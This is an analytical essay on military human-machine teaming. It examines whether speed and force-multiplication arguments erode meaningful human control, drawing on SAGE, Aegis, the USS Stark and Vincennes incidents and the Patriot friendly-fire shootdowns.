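# Speed and force multiplication as reasons for pairing soldiers with AI, and what they do to human control

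## The two arguments and the terms they use

Human–machine teaming is the military practice of dividing a task between people and partly autonomous machines. Examples include a radar operator working with software that ranks incoming aircraft and a pilot directing several uncrewed aircraft. *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024), a policy guide from a British and an American think tank, distinguishes teaming from the use of ordinary tools. A gunner knows what a howitzer will do, whereas a drone that classifies targets on its own produces information the operator has to take into account, and the operator's orders in turn limit what the drone does. Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues expect people to do better where a task depends on context, and machines where it requires speed, precision or very large volumes of data. They distinguish teaming from full autonomy,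 in which people do nothing after design and launch, but think teaming could be a step towards it.

Armed forces give two main reasons for building such teams. One is response time, because some threats arrive too fast for a person to deal with. The other is force multiplication, which means that a few people with machines can do the work of many. Official writing tends to treat the two as one. In a UK government concept note of May 2024, Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle wrote that the "speed and quantity" of operational data outpace people's ability to make informed decisions. But speed concerns how long one decision takes, and quantity concerns how many decisions there are. A machine can solve either problem without solving the other. A gun that fires automatically at incoming shells may need as large a crew as before, while a program that sorts a month of satellite photographs may replace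 a hundred analysts on a task that isn't urgent. So evidence for one argument isn't automatically evidence for the other.

### Response time

The time budget runs from the moment a sensor first picks up a threat to the last moment at which a response can still work. Within it the defender has to recognise the threat, decide what to do and do it. That gives a simple test:

> detection time + decision time + action time < time budget

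Suppose a ship's radar picks up a missile 24 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, and the crew must destroy it at least 3 kilometres out. The missile covers those 21 kilometres in 70 seconds. If the radar needs 5 seconds to confirm the contact and an interceptor needs 20 to launch and reach the missile, the crew have 45 seconds to decide. At 600 metres a second, the missile covers the distance in 35 seconds, but detection and interception still take 25, so the crew have 10. At 900 metres a second, it takes about 23 seconds, which is less than detection and interception need, so the defence fails no matter who or what makes the decision.

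The argument for machine decisions therefore applies only when the time budget is long enough for detection and action but too short to include a human decision as well. If the budget is longer, people have time to decide. If it is shorter, a faster decision doesn't help, and the defender needs a better radar or a faster interceptor. Whether people are too slow depends on all four quantities, so the missile's speed alone isn't enough to show it.

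Another way to pass the test is to keep the person's decision but make it earlier. Before any missile appears, a captain can authorise the ship's defences to fire at whatever matches a set description. The captain has then decided about a class of future events without looking at the particular missile. Much of the dispute over human control is about whether this advance decision is enough.

### Boyd's loop and the idea of deciding faster than the enemy

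Military writers often put the case for speed another way, saying that the side that decides faster wins. This language comes from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and strategist whose lecture slides appear in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*. Boyd described each side in a conflict as repeatedly observing, orienting, deciding and acting, a cycle now known as the OODA loop. In the orientation step, people fit what they have observed into a picture of the situation.

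Boyd developed the idea from air combat. He wanted a fighter that could gain and lose energy faster than its opponent while out-turning it, so that its pilot could choose when to engage and make an attacker overshoot. He then generalised this, arguing that a force should work at a faster tempo than its adversary or, better, "get inside" the adversary's loop, so that the adversary cannot form an accurate picture of events. His examples included the German campaign of 1940 and the American F-86 against the MiG-15 in Korea.

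Boyd's argument differs from the time-budget test because it compares a force with an opponent, who can speed up too. For a ship under missile attack, physics fixes the time budget. Once the defence fits inside it, further speed gains little against that missile, and the crew can use any spare seconds for checking. On Boyd's view, no force is ever fast enough, and every second of checking looks like lost time. Ian Palmer, a US Air Force lieutenant, reached roughly this conclusion in *Accelerating Decision-Making Through Human-Machine Teaming*, a prize-winning doctrine essay of 2024. He argued that as long as people make the decisions, they will be the limiting factor in the loop, so the Air Force should reduce their role "whenever possible".

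Boyd's work supports the speed argument less well than the shared vocabulary suggests. INFORMS (2010), a professional society for operations research, called "the shorter OODA loop always wins" a common oversimplification of his thinking. *Speed versus Quickness*, an essay on Slightly East of New, a website about Boyd's ideas, separates raw speed from the "quickness" he cared about, which depends on how the opposing loops interact. Boyd's slides pair compressing one's own time with stretching out the adversary's, and they include clouding or distorting what the adversary observes, which deception can do without speed. A machine that decides quickly from a wrong picture of the situation has shortened the loop by damaging its second step, orientation, which seems counterproductive on Boyd's own terms.

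### Force multiplication

A force multiplier is anything that lets a force achieve what would otherwise need a larger one. The concept is much older than AI. During the Vietnam War, about 800 sorties with unguided bombs only mildly damaged the Thanh Hóa Bridge. A mission of 12 aircraft, eight of them carrying laser-guided bombs, then destroyed one of its spans. For teams of people and machines the measure is a ratio:

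> multiplier = output per person with the machine ÷ output per person without it

When two groups achieve the same result, the force multiplier is the larger headcount divided by the smaller. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examines how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed a targeting program called the Maven Smart System. It gives an example in which the multiplier is about 100: with about 20 people in its targeting cell, the corps matched the performance of a cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history.

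The figure deserves some caution. The corps developed the system through exercises, so the comparison is probably between exercise results and a wartime record. The 20 people counted also presumably exclude the engineers from the private companies, at least 21 of them, that took part in the development. Kaushal and colleagues note more generally that repairing and supplying machines can create new jobs, so fewer operators need not mean a smaller force. "Output" is also ambiguous. If it means targets processed, a cell can double its multiplier by processing targets twice as fast, whether or not they were the right targets.

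Both arguments apply to a saturation attack, in which more weapons arrive at once than the defenders can handle. Palmer describes an air-defence organisation in which one authority identifies an aircraft, another commits a weapon or fighter against it and a third permits the engagement. This works against a single drone, but if the enemy sends several to different parts of the theatre, the same people have to handle several engagements at once. Suppose an officer needs 20 seconds per decision and each drone leaves 60 seconds for deciding. If the drones arrive together, the officer can deal with three. A fourth drone fails the time-budget test even though it is no faster than the others, because its 60 seconds run out before the officer can look at it.

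Commanders can split the theatre into regions under separate officers. Palmer objects that delegating further only passes the problem down to the next person. That is too strong, since twice as many officers can handle twice as many drones. The better objection is that an enemy can probably add cheap drones faster than a defender can train officers.

### Review time

Both arguments affect how closely people can examine each decision. Review time puts a number on it:

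> review time = reviewers on duty × working seconds per reviewer ÷ number of decisions

Take an invented command post with three reviewers, who normally have ten minutes to examine ten possible targets.

| Situation | Reviewers | Seconds each | Decisions | Review time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 | 600 | 10 | 180 seconds |
| Shorter clock | 3 | 60 | 10 | 18 seconds |
| More decisions | 3 | 600 | 100 | 18 seconds |
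| Both | 3 | 60 | 100 | 1.8 seconds |

Speed shortens the time available for review, and force multiplication adds decisions to review. When both apply, the losses in time per decision multiply. If the force also uses the machine to cut staff, with one reviewer replacing three, the last figure drops to 0.6 seconds. Hiring more reviewers restores the time but gives up some of the force multiplication that justified the machine.

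Review time is an average, and it measures only how long reviewers spend, not how well they use the time. Good software can help them do more in each second by gathering the evidence in one place or, if it does so reliably, by discarding obvious non-targets before a person sees them. So a fall in review time doesn't prove that decisions have become worse, though it does limit what a reviewer can have done.

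In the Maven case, Probasco reports that army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a 20-person cell handled them all and everyone did nothing but review, a reviewer would have 72 seconds for each decision. If only five of the 20 reviewed, each would have 18 seconds per decision. Eighteen seconds might be enough to recognise a tank in open desert, but it seems too short to establish who is inside a house.

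### The targeting cycle and where the person stands

A decision to fire comes near the end of the targeting cycle, which soldiers also call the kill chain. In the exercises Probasco studied, troops find possible targets, identify and locate them, filter out those they cannot lawfully attack, rank the rest, assign them to units and fire. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage. Software can take over work at any of these steps.

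The length of the cycle is the sum of its steps, so speeding up one step helps only in proportion to its share of the total. If analysing images takes five hours and a commander's approval takes five minutes, removing the commander saves less than 2% of the time. Whether people are the bottleneck has to be measured in each case. Faster early steps also deliver more candidate targets to the person who approves strikes, so the time spent reviewing each one can fall sharply even if the approval rules stay the same.

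Writers describe that person's position in relation to a loop. With a person in the loop, the machine cannot act until someone approves. With a person on the loop, it acts unless someone stops it. With people out of the loop, it acts and nobody can intervene in time. Palmer thinks requiring approval suits cases where oversight is critical but loses much of the benefit of automation, and concedes that when a person has a veto, it can be hard to settle how or when they can step in. The time available to intervene matters as much as the design, because an operator who has a veto but only half a second to use it is in practice out of the loop.

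The position is often a setting that the force chooses. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. But according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final call on each engagement, which puts a person in the loop. Palmer would have commanders change the position during a campaign, moving to a veto when a swarm approaches. Human control over the same hardware can therefore vary greatly from one day to the next.

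### Weapons that select targets and software that recommends them

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. This includes weapons with a person on the loop, meaning a supervisor who can veto an attack. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. For example, a missile that homes in on a chosen ship is semi-autonomous. An operator can approve a particular formation of tanks as a group, but not every tank of a given model.

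A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends options and leaves the decision to a person. The Maven Smart System, for example, highlights objects in images and carries a strike request up the chain of command for approval. An autonomous weapon selects the target itself, while a decision-support system advises a person who does. This distinction is clear in principle but harder to maintain as review time shrinks. A person who approves a ranked list at two seconds an item formally makes every decision, though the software has done nearly all of the selecting. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, argues for treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would bring such software under the rules for weapons.

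The standard for whether someone is really in charge is usually called meaningful human control, a phrase with several competing versions. As a working definition, it requires that people have the information, time and power to make a real decision about the use of force. The system's label and the person's position in the loop don't settle whether those requirements are met. A reviewer with ten minutes but a misleading display lacks the information, and an operator who can only accept the machine's plan or let the ship be hit has very little power.

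## 1950s to 1988: Air defence becomes too fast for people alone

### SAGE

In the 1950s a group of scientists and engineers, many from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), persuaded a reluctant US Air Force to build a continental network of air-defence computers called SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment). MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which owes its existence to the project, traces the project's origins to September 1949, when a US weather aircraft returned from east of Kamchatka with radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic test. American air defence then still worked much as it had in the Second World War, with people tracking aircraft by hand.

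Adding people to that arrangement didn't help much, because the bottleneck was sorting sightings, and more observers only produced more sightings to sort. In The Computer Museum History Center's *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998), the transcript of a public lecture, the historian Paul Edwards describes the Ground Observer Corps, in which up to 305,000 volunteers watched the sky from 8,000 posts and telephoned sightings to the nearest air base. They mistook airliners and birds for Soviet bombers. By the time an air base had checked a report, a real bomber would already have arrived, so commanders ignored the reports.

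The same transcript includes the narration of an Air Force film about SAGE, which argues for speed by warning that in a mass raid, bombers could arrive "before we could determine their tracks". The warning is about how long tracking takes and has little to do with how fast officers decide. If radar picks up a bomber 450 kilometres from the coast, the bomber arrives in half an hour at 900 kilometres an hour, or in 15 minutes at twice that speed. Fifteen minutes is enough for an officer to decide whether to send fighters, unless the staff need all of it to work out where the bombers are.

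SAGE's designers automated the work before and after the decision. *Sage*, a late-1950s paper by three of the system's engineers, Everett, Zraket and Bennington, describes the process. Radars sent their readings over telephone lines to a direction centre, where a computer with almost 60,000 vacuum tubes placed them on a common map and calculated the position and velocity of every aircraft. The computer also predicted where fighters could intercept, sent them guidance, and refreshed the operators' displays every two and a half seconds. Operators identified the aircraft, chose the weapons and decided whether to commit them. The engineers thought these tactical judgements were the most important reason for keeping people in the system.

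More than 100 Air Force staff worked in each centre, and there were 24 centres at full deployment, according to MITRE, a non-profit company that worked on SAGE. People were therefore in the loop each time weapons were committed, but the computer strongly influenced what they saw. It filtered the picture for each operator and could force an urgent display onto a console. It could also reject an operator's instruction and show the reason on a small screen.

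Edwards reports that SAGE's computers were out of service for only one to ten hours a year, which was remarkable for the period. But he thinks the system probably wouldn't have worked in a war, because an enemy could easily have jammed it and its testers had fudged many of the tests. According to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*, the main threat had shifted from aircraft to missiles by the time SAGE was fully operational in 1963. Faster tracking was of little use against ballistic missiles because the defenders had nothing in service that could shoot them down.

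### Licklider's record of his own working time

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) was unimpressed by what he called "semi-automatic" systems. He wrote that their designers had set out to automate everything and fallen short, leaving people to do mainly what the engineers had found infeasible to automate. He didn't name SAGE in that passage, though its full name was Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. Elsewhere in the paper he used SAGE as a more favourable example, because its computer suggested courses of action to its operators.

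He wanted to divide the work according to what people and computers each did well, so he first recorded what he did in the hours he regarded as devoted to work during the spring and summer of 1957. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by searching, calculating, plotting graphs and instructing an assistant how to plot them. When he had to compare six experiments on how background noise affects the intelligibility of speech, he needed several hours to put the results into comparable form and then a few seconds to see the answer.

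Licklider therefore gave computers the routine work between decisions: retrieving and transforming data, running simulations, testing hypotheses against the evidence and making elementary evaluations where there was a sound statistical basis. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle very unlikely situations, whose combined probability, he noted, is often much too large to ignore. If a machine's designers have failed to anticipate 1,000 events, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring on a given day, the program will face a situation it wasn't built for on roughly one day in ten.

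His 85% also implies a limit on force multiplication, although he didn't calculate it. If a computer takes over all the preparation, the person can spend the whole day on the remaining 15% of the work and handle about 6.7 times as many problems (1 ÷ 0.15), giving each one as much thought as before. Handling more than that means giving each problem less thought. If the computer takes over only half of the preparation, the limit falls to about 1.7 times as many.

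These figures come only from Licklider's diary, and he admitted that a sample of one was inadequate. He was also a researcher at a desk, whose working day may have been quite different from that of an officer in a direction centre. More seriously, preparation can be part of understanding. Licklider knew that no two of his six experiments had used the same measure of noise because he had done the conversions. Someone who saw only the finished graph might never learn that the results had needed converting.

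Licklider also cared about speed. He imagined a commander trying to direct a battle with the computers of his day. The commander would formulate the problem one day, spend the next with a programmer and wait until the following week for 47 seconds of calculation, by which time the battle would be over. Licklider wanted computers that could take part in thinking as it happened. He expected machines to eventually surpass people at most kinds of thinking, and cited an Air Force study group's estimate that they would not be able to do much military problem-solving alone before 1980. He wrote that the partnership between people and computers in the meantime might last 10 years or 500.

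### The sea-skimming missile

By the 1980s naval crews had to deal with a threat that left far less time than a bomber did. An anti-ship missile that flies a few metres above the water stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is quite close. The distance at which a ship's radar can first detect it depends on two heights:

> distance in km ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height), with heights in metres

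The formula comes from the distance to the horizon, which is about √(2*Rh*) from a height *h* above a sphere of radius *R*. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, so engineers set *R* to four-thirds of the Earth's radius, which gives 4.12√*h* kilometres when *h* is in metres. An antenna 20 metres up has a horizon 18.4 kilometres away, and a missile at 5 metres has one 9.2 kilometres away. The radar can detect the missile once the two horizons meet, at about 28 kilometres.

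The missile covers that distance in 93 seconds at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, and in 40 seconds at 700 metres a second, about twice the speed of sound. If the crew have to destroy it at least 3 kilometres out, they have 83 seconds against the subsonic missile and 36 against the supersonic one. The table gives invented but fairly generous times for a crew who do everything themselves.

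| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| A radar operator notices the contact and reports it | 10 |
| Others query its identity and check it against known flights | 15 |
| The officer in charge takes in the reports and decides | 15 |
| The crew assign a weapon and lock a radar onto the missile | 10 |
| The weapon launches and reaches the missile | 15 |
| **Total** | **65** |

The crew can stop the subsonic missile with 18 seconds to spare, but they are 29 seconds too late to stop the supersonic one. Suppose a computer does the noticing, identifying and assigning in 5 seconds and leaves the officer the same 15 seconds to decide. The total falls to 35 seconds, so the officer can remain in the loop with less than a second to spare. If two missiles arrive together and the officer considers them one after the other, the second one gets through.

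A taller mast adds little warning time, because the distance to the horizon grows only with the square root of the antenna's height. Doubling the height to 40 metres adds less than 8 kilometres, or 11 seconds against the supersonic missile. Putting the radar in an aircraft adds far more. From 9,000 metres, the horizon for a missile at 5 metres is about 400 kilometres away. That is well beyond the range of many anti-ship missiles, so the crew can follow the attacking aircraft before it fires. Whether people are too slow therefore depends partly on where the force has put its sensors.

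### Phalanx and Aegis: deciding in advance

The US Navy responded with equipment that could carry out the whole sequence by itself, with controls that let the crew choose how much of it to hand over. Phalanx, a ship's last defence, is a rapid-firing gun with its own radar and computer. It can hit a missile only over the final kilometre or two of the missile's approach. A subsonic missile crosses 1.5 kilometres in 5 seconds and a supersonic one in about 2, so an operator who starts considering whether to shoot only once the target is in range will probably be too late.

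Broadly, Phalanx has a manual mode, in which it finds and tracks the target but an operator has to order it to fire. In automatic mode, it fires at anything that meets its criteria, such as a fast object heading for the ship, unless someone stops it. The crew can also leave it on stand-by, or set it to automatic and apply a separate "hold fire" control.

Aegis works on a larger scale. It connects a powerful radar, computers and missile launchers, and can track many aircraft and missiles at once. Crews can set rules that define classes of targets by features such as speed, height, direction and response to identification signals. For each class, they choose whether the system leaves every step to the operators, prepares an attack and waits for approval, or fires unless someone intervenes. The US Army's Patriot air-defence missile system gives its crews a similar choice.

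Whether a captain is right to decide in advance to fire depends on what else could match the target's description. Very few harmless things fly straight at a warship just above the waves at 300 metres a second. A rule for targets at 13,000 feet needs much more information to separate an attacker from an airliner, because many harmless aircraft fly towards warships at that height.

### USS Stark, 1987

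On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at USS Stark, an American frigate patrolling the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. Both hit. Crane (2019), in *Remembering the attack on the USS Stark*, gives the toll as 37 dead and 21 wounded. The ship had both Phalanx and anti-aircraft missiles on board, but its crew fired nothing.

The chronology below comes from the formal investigation of 1987, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released with many passages removed. The times are approximate.

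| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:15 | The captain tells the officer running the operations room to keep a close eye on an Iraqi aircraft that a US radar plane is tracking |
| 20:50 | The sailor who operates Phalanx leaves for the toilet |
| 21:01 | Stark's own radar picks up the aircraft |
| 21:03 | An operator asks to send a radio warning, and the officer tells him to wait |
| 21:05 | The aircraft turns towards the ship from about 60 kilometres away, and nobody notices |
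| 21:07 | The aircraft fires its first missile, and the officer notices the turn and sends for the captain |
| 21:08 | The aircraft fires its second missile, and a sailor goes to arm the decoy launchers |
| 21:09 | Both missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart |

The officer in charge had assumed that the aircraft would fly past. Nobody was operating the weapons-control console, and the officer who went to do so first had to ask the ship's second-in-command, who was sitting there, to move. The captain was not on the bridge and did not answer in his cabin. A lookout's call of "missile inbound" never reached the officer in charge. Arming the decoy launchers took about 45 seconds, longer than a supersonic missile takes to arrive from the radar horizon. Phalanx remained on stand-by throughout.

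Stark's crew had more time than the sea-skimming calculation might suggest. They had about eight minutes between detecting the aircraft and the first hit, and about two between the first launch and the first hit. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the investigation, concluded that the ship's combat system, "if properly employed", could have defended it before the first hit. People could have responded in the time available that evening, but those on duty weren't paying attention.

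This is still a good argument for automation, though it concerns vigilance more than speed. After weeks of watching aircraft fly past, crews find it hard to stay alert for one that attacks. Software in automatic mode applies the same test every second, whether or not anyone is at the console. With automatic fire, the crew would also not have needed to find the captain, fill the empty post and pass on the lookout's call within two minutes.

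It is less clear that automatic fire would have saved the ship. U.S. Navy investigators recorded that Phalanx had been failing one of its tests intermittently because of a badly connected wire, and that the crew hadn't fired it in nearly two months. The missiles came in from ahead and to the left, and the ship never turned to give its weapons a clear field of fire. Stark's device for automatically detecting and tracking aircraft was also out of order, and nobody had filed the report that should have flagged the fault. Someone would also have had to switch Phalanx to automatic beforehand, and the captain and the officer in charge disagreed about which state of readiness the ship was in.

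### USS Vincennes, 1988

After the attack on Stark, the US military revised its rules for the Gulf and stressed that captains didn't have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried Aegis, was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civilian and military aircraft. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight to Dubai and was running 27 minutes late. Seven minutes after take-off, the cruiser destroyed it with two missiles, killing all of the roughly 290 people on board.

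The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs those minutes from testimony and the ship's data tapes, and the two sources differ sharply.

| | What the crew reported afterwards | What the ship's system recorded before the missiles hit |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 7,800 feet and descending | Nearly 13,000 feet and climbing |
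| Speed | 445 knots | About 385 knots |
| Identification signal | A military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used | Only the airliner's assigned civilian code |

The crew's first error was to identify the airliner as an F-14. Aircraft carry a transponder, a radio that answers a radar's query with a code. About three minutes after take-off, an operator's equipment briefly displayed a code that the crew associated with F-14s. The investigators concluded that he had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas but had failed to move the area his equipment was querying as the aircraft flew on. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis matched transponder replies to aircraft automatically and never attached the military code to the airliner. But the operator announced an F-14, and most of the people in the operations room believed him. One officer saw the aircraft climbing,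 jumped up and said that it might be a commercial flight. Captain Rogers, who was in command, raised a hand to acknowledge him.

When the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, the sailor responsible for the air picture began reporting that it was descending. His own console would have shown it climbing. The investigators considered that he might have misread the console, or that he had called out the decreasing range and others had mistaken it for altitude. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress who is already convinced of a story unconsciously changes new information to fit it. The crew's memory of 7,800 feet came from the airliner's fall, when it passed through that height 33 seconds after the missile hit.

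The captain's main adviser on air threats had the correct height on a readout in front of him, but he passed on the wrong one without looking. He later said of the sailors reporting to him, "I had no reason to doubt them." The large screens the captain used couldn't show height in real time. To use the correct height from Aegis, someone had to look at a smaller display and compare one number with the last, and nobody in the chain between the sailor and the captain did.

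Rogers had little time. He became aware of the aircraft about 3 minutes 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of the ship's guns jammed, and a hard turn to aim the other threw books and equipment off the desks. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, estimated that the captain really had less than a minute to decide. Rogers used some of the time he had to hold back. He had said he would fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but he waited, and the ship launched its missiles when the airliner was 10 miles away.

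USS Sides, another American ship about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft, and its captain judged that the plane wasn't a threat. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as an Iranian passenger flight. Sides had older equipment, but it wasn't in a gunfight and the airliner wasn't flying straight at it. Those two differences presumably helped, so comparing the ships can't isolate the effect of stress. It does show that a crew could reach the right answer with the information available that morning.

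The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have decided the outcome, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked within the remaining 9 miles. Crowe also argued that without the F-14 report the crew would have kept treating the contact as "unidentified assumed hostile" and would probably have done the same thing. The officers were judging their own service, and they didn't have Iran's evidence, including the flight recorder. But the finding that the airliner never descended counts against the crew, and the tapes strongly support it.

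The investigators thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's computers alone. Whether a fully automatic Aegis would have spared the airliner depends on the rule its crew had given it. Aegis could measure height and speed, but it couldn't tell what type of aircraft it was tracking. If set to fire at any unidentified aircraft that came within 10 miles and ignored repeated warnings, it would have shot down Flight 655 without any human error. An exemption for climbing aircraft would have spared the airliner, but someone would have had to think of it in advance and be willing to accept the risk Crowe described.

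The investigators listed the attack on Stark among the influences on Rogers's decision to fire. A crew that fires sooner is less likely to be hit by a missile but more likely to shoot down an airliner. Only better information or more time reduces both risks. Aegis provided some of both, with fast and accurate tracking from 47 miles out. Rogers was fully in the loop, since he turned the firing key himself, but by then the correct height had passed through several people who were sure the aircraft was a fighter.

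## 1991 to 2012: Patriot's errors and the study of people supervising machines

### How Patriot classified its targets

A battery of the US Army's Patriot system has a radar, a control station and missile launchers. Its computer tracks objects in the sky and classifies them, for example as aircraft or ballistic missiles. The crew must authorise each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode Patriot fires unless they stop it.

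*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, thinks near-autonomous operation suited Safeguard because little else flies at that height and a nuclear war would have justified taking big risks. Patriot covers lower and more crowded airspace, where objects are much easier to misidentify. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use the automatic mode.

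That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles. Intercepting a ballistic missile involves too many steps in too little time for people to take part in each one, so crews switched to automatic. Hawley thinks the Army came home complacent about how well this had worked, though there had been at least one serious failure. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, describes how a Patriot battery failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran. A timing error in the software grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists had written a fix but hadn't hurried to install it, because they didn't expect crews to go so long without restarting the computer. The crew's ability to veto an engagement didn't help, because the system had missed a real missile.

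Patriot classified objects largely by how they flew, and also sent each one an IFF (identification friend or foe) transponder query. According to MIT Technology Review, the crew saw the computer's classifications as icons on a screen. If they doubted an icon, they could check the IFF result, ask their headquarters what other radars had seen, or wait to see whether the object kept flying like a missile.

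### The Tornado, March 2003

Early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing the pilot and navigator. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, its path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent an IFF query and got no answer. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired to defend themselves.

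Most of the checks the crew might have used had failed before that minute began. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded the codes for it into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. McCarthy (2013) points out in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* that the battery was left with only one way to identify the aircraft, and that it failed too.

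The crew could still have waited, and the inquiry found that Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the object had been an anti-radiation missile, it might have destroyed their radar and perhaps killed them while they waited. The Army had also taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and included little about false alarms or the weapons Iraq had. The computer's criteria were just as general, because they had to cover anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The inquiry considered that much tighter criteria, based on the known Iraqi threat, would have been better.

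US investigators found no negligence by the crew (American Forces Press Service, 2004) and concluded that they had followed the procedures and rules of engagement. Under the working definition of meaningful human control, the crew had the power to hold fire and a little time to do so, but almost no independent information about what they were shooting at.

### The F/A-18, April 2003

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Hawley reports that batteries kept Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so Patriot could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

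On 2 April, Patriot reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. *Machine Failing* attributes the false track to several Patriot radars working close together, whose pulses could combine to produce a false trajectory when they followed the same aircraft. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries only to prepare, but they were still in automatic mode, so the order had the effect of a command to fire. Patriot's newest interceptor uses its own seeker to find the target as it gets close. Hawley believes it looked for the missile, found nothing and picked up a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

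The standby arrangement had formally put a person back in the loop, because no launcher could fire without a human order. But the officer didn't know, or had forgotten in the rush, what his order would do. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and that the board was judging with hindsight.

The Air Force then barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley says ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for seeking authorisation to be practical. Patriot had no more ballistic missiles to engage during the invasion, so the restriction's effect on defence against them went untested.

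### Rare errors and even rarer enemies

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, called Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

How bad the shootdowns look depends on the denominator. US batteries carried out 11 engagements, according to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, so two friendly aircraft made up 18% of them. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and two in 41,000 is roughly one in 20,000. For a crew deciding whether to believe an alarm, the more useful figure is the first:

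> share of engagements that are mistakes = friendly aircraft engaged ÷ (friendly aircraft engaged + enemy missiles engaged)

With nine enemy missiles, the share is 2 ÷ 11, or 18%. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles during the same 41,000 sorties and Patriot had engaged them all, the share would have been 2 ÷ 902, or about 0.2%. The software would have been just as likely to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, but a crew who believed every alarm would nearly always have been right.

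The Defense Science Board made much the same point without the arithmetic. It thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor fit for a war in which friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. That ratio probably overstates how often Patriot encountered friendly aircraft, since many of the flights presumably never came near a battery. Counting only shootdowns, however, understates how often Patriot made errors. Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery, though nobody was hurt.

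The board found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that air-defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". Its main recommendation for Patriot was to give operators more oversight and control. That would have helped in the F/A-18 case, where the officer didn't intend to fire. It would have helped less in the Tornado case, because the Patriot crew chose to fire and had been given little reason not to. Working IFF and a link to headquarters would probably have helped that crew more.

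### Why the crews trusted Patriot

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how to make crews vigilant at the right time when their job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The question reached Hawley, who wasn't surprised by the shootdowns. He had warned the Army in a 1992 paper against relying on the automatic mode.

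Hawley's team traced the problem to Patriot's designers, who had automated what they could and left the rest to the crews, paying little attention to what that would involve or whether people could do it. Operational tests then showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Software upgrades didn't fully solve this, and training didn't incorporate the warnings. Crews practised set routines until they could perform them well, which convinced them and their commanders that they were ready for combat. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts. It acknowledged in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air.

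So the crews had good reasons, given what they knew, to believe what the screen showed. Their instructors had told them to, and in their experience it had usually been right.

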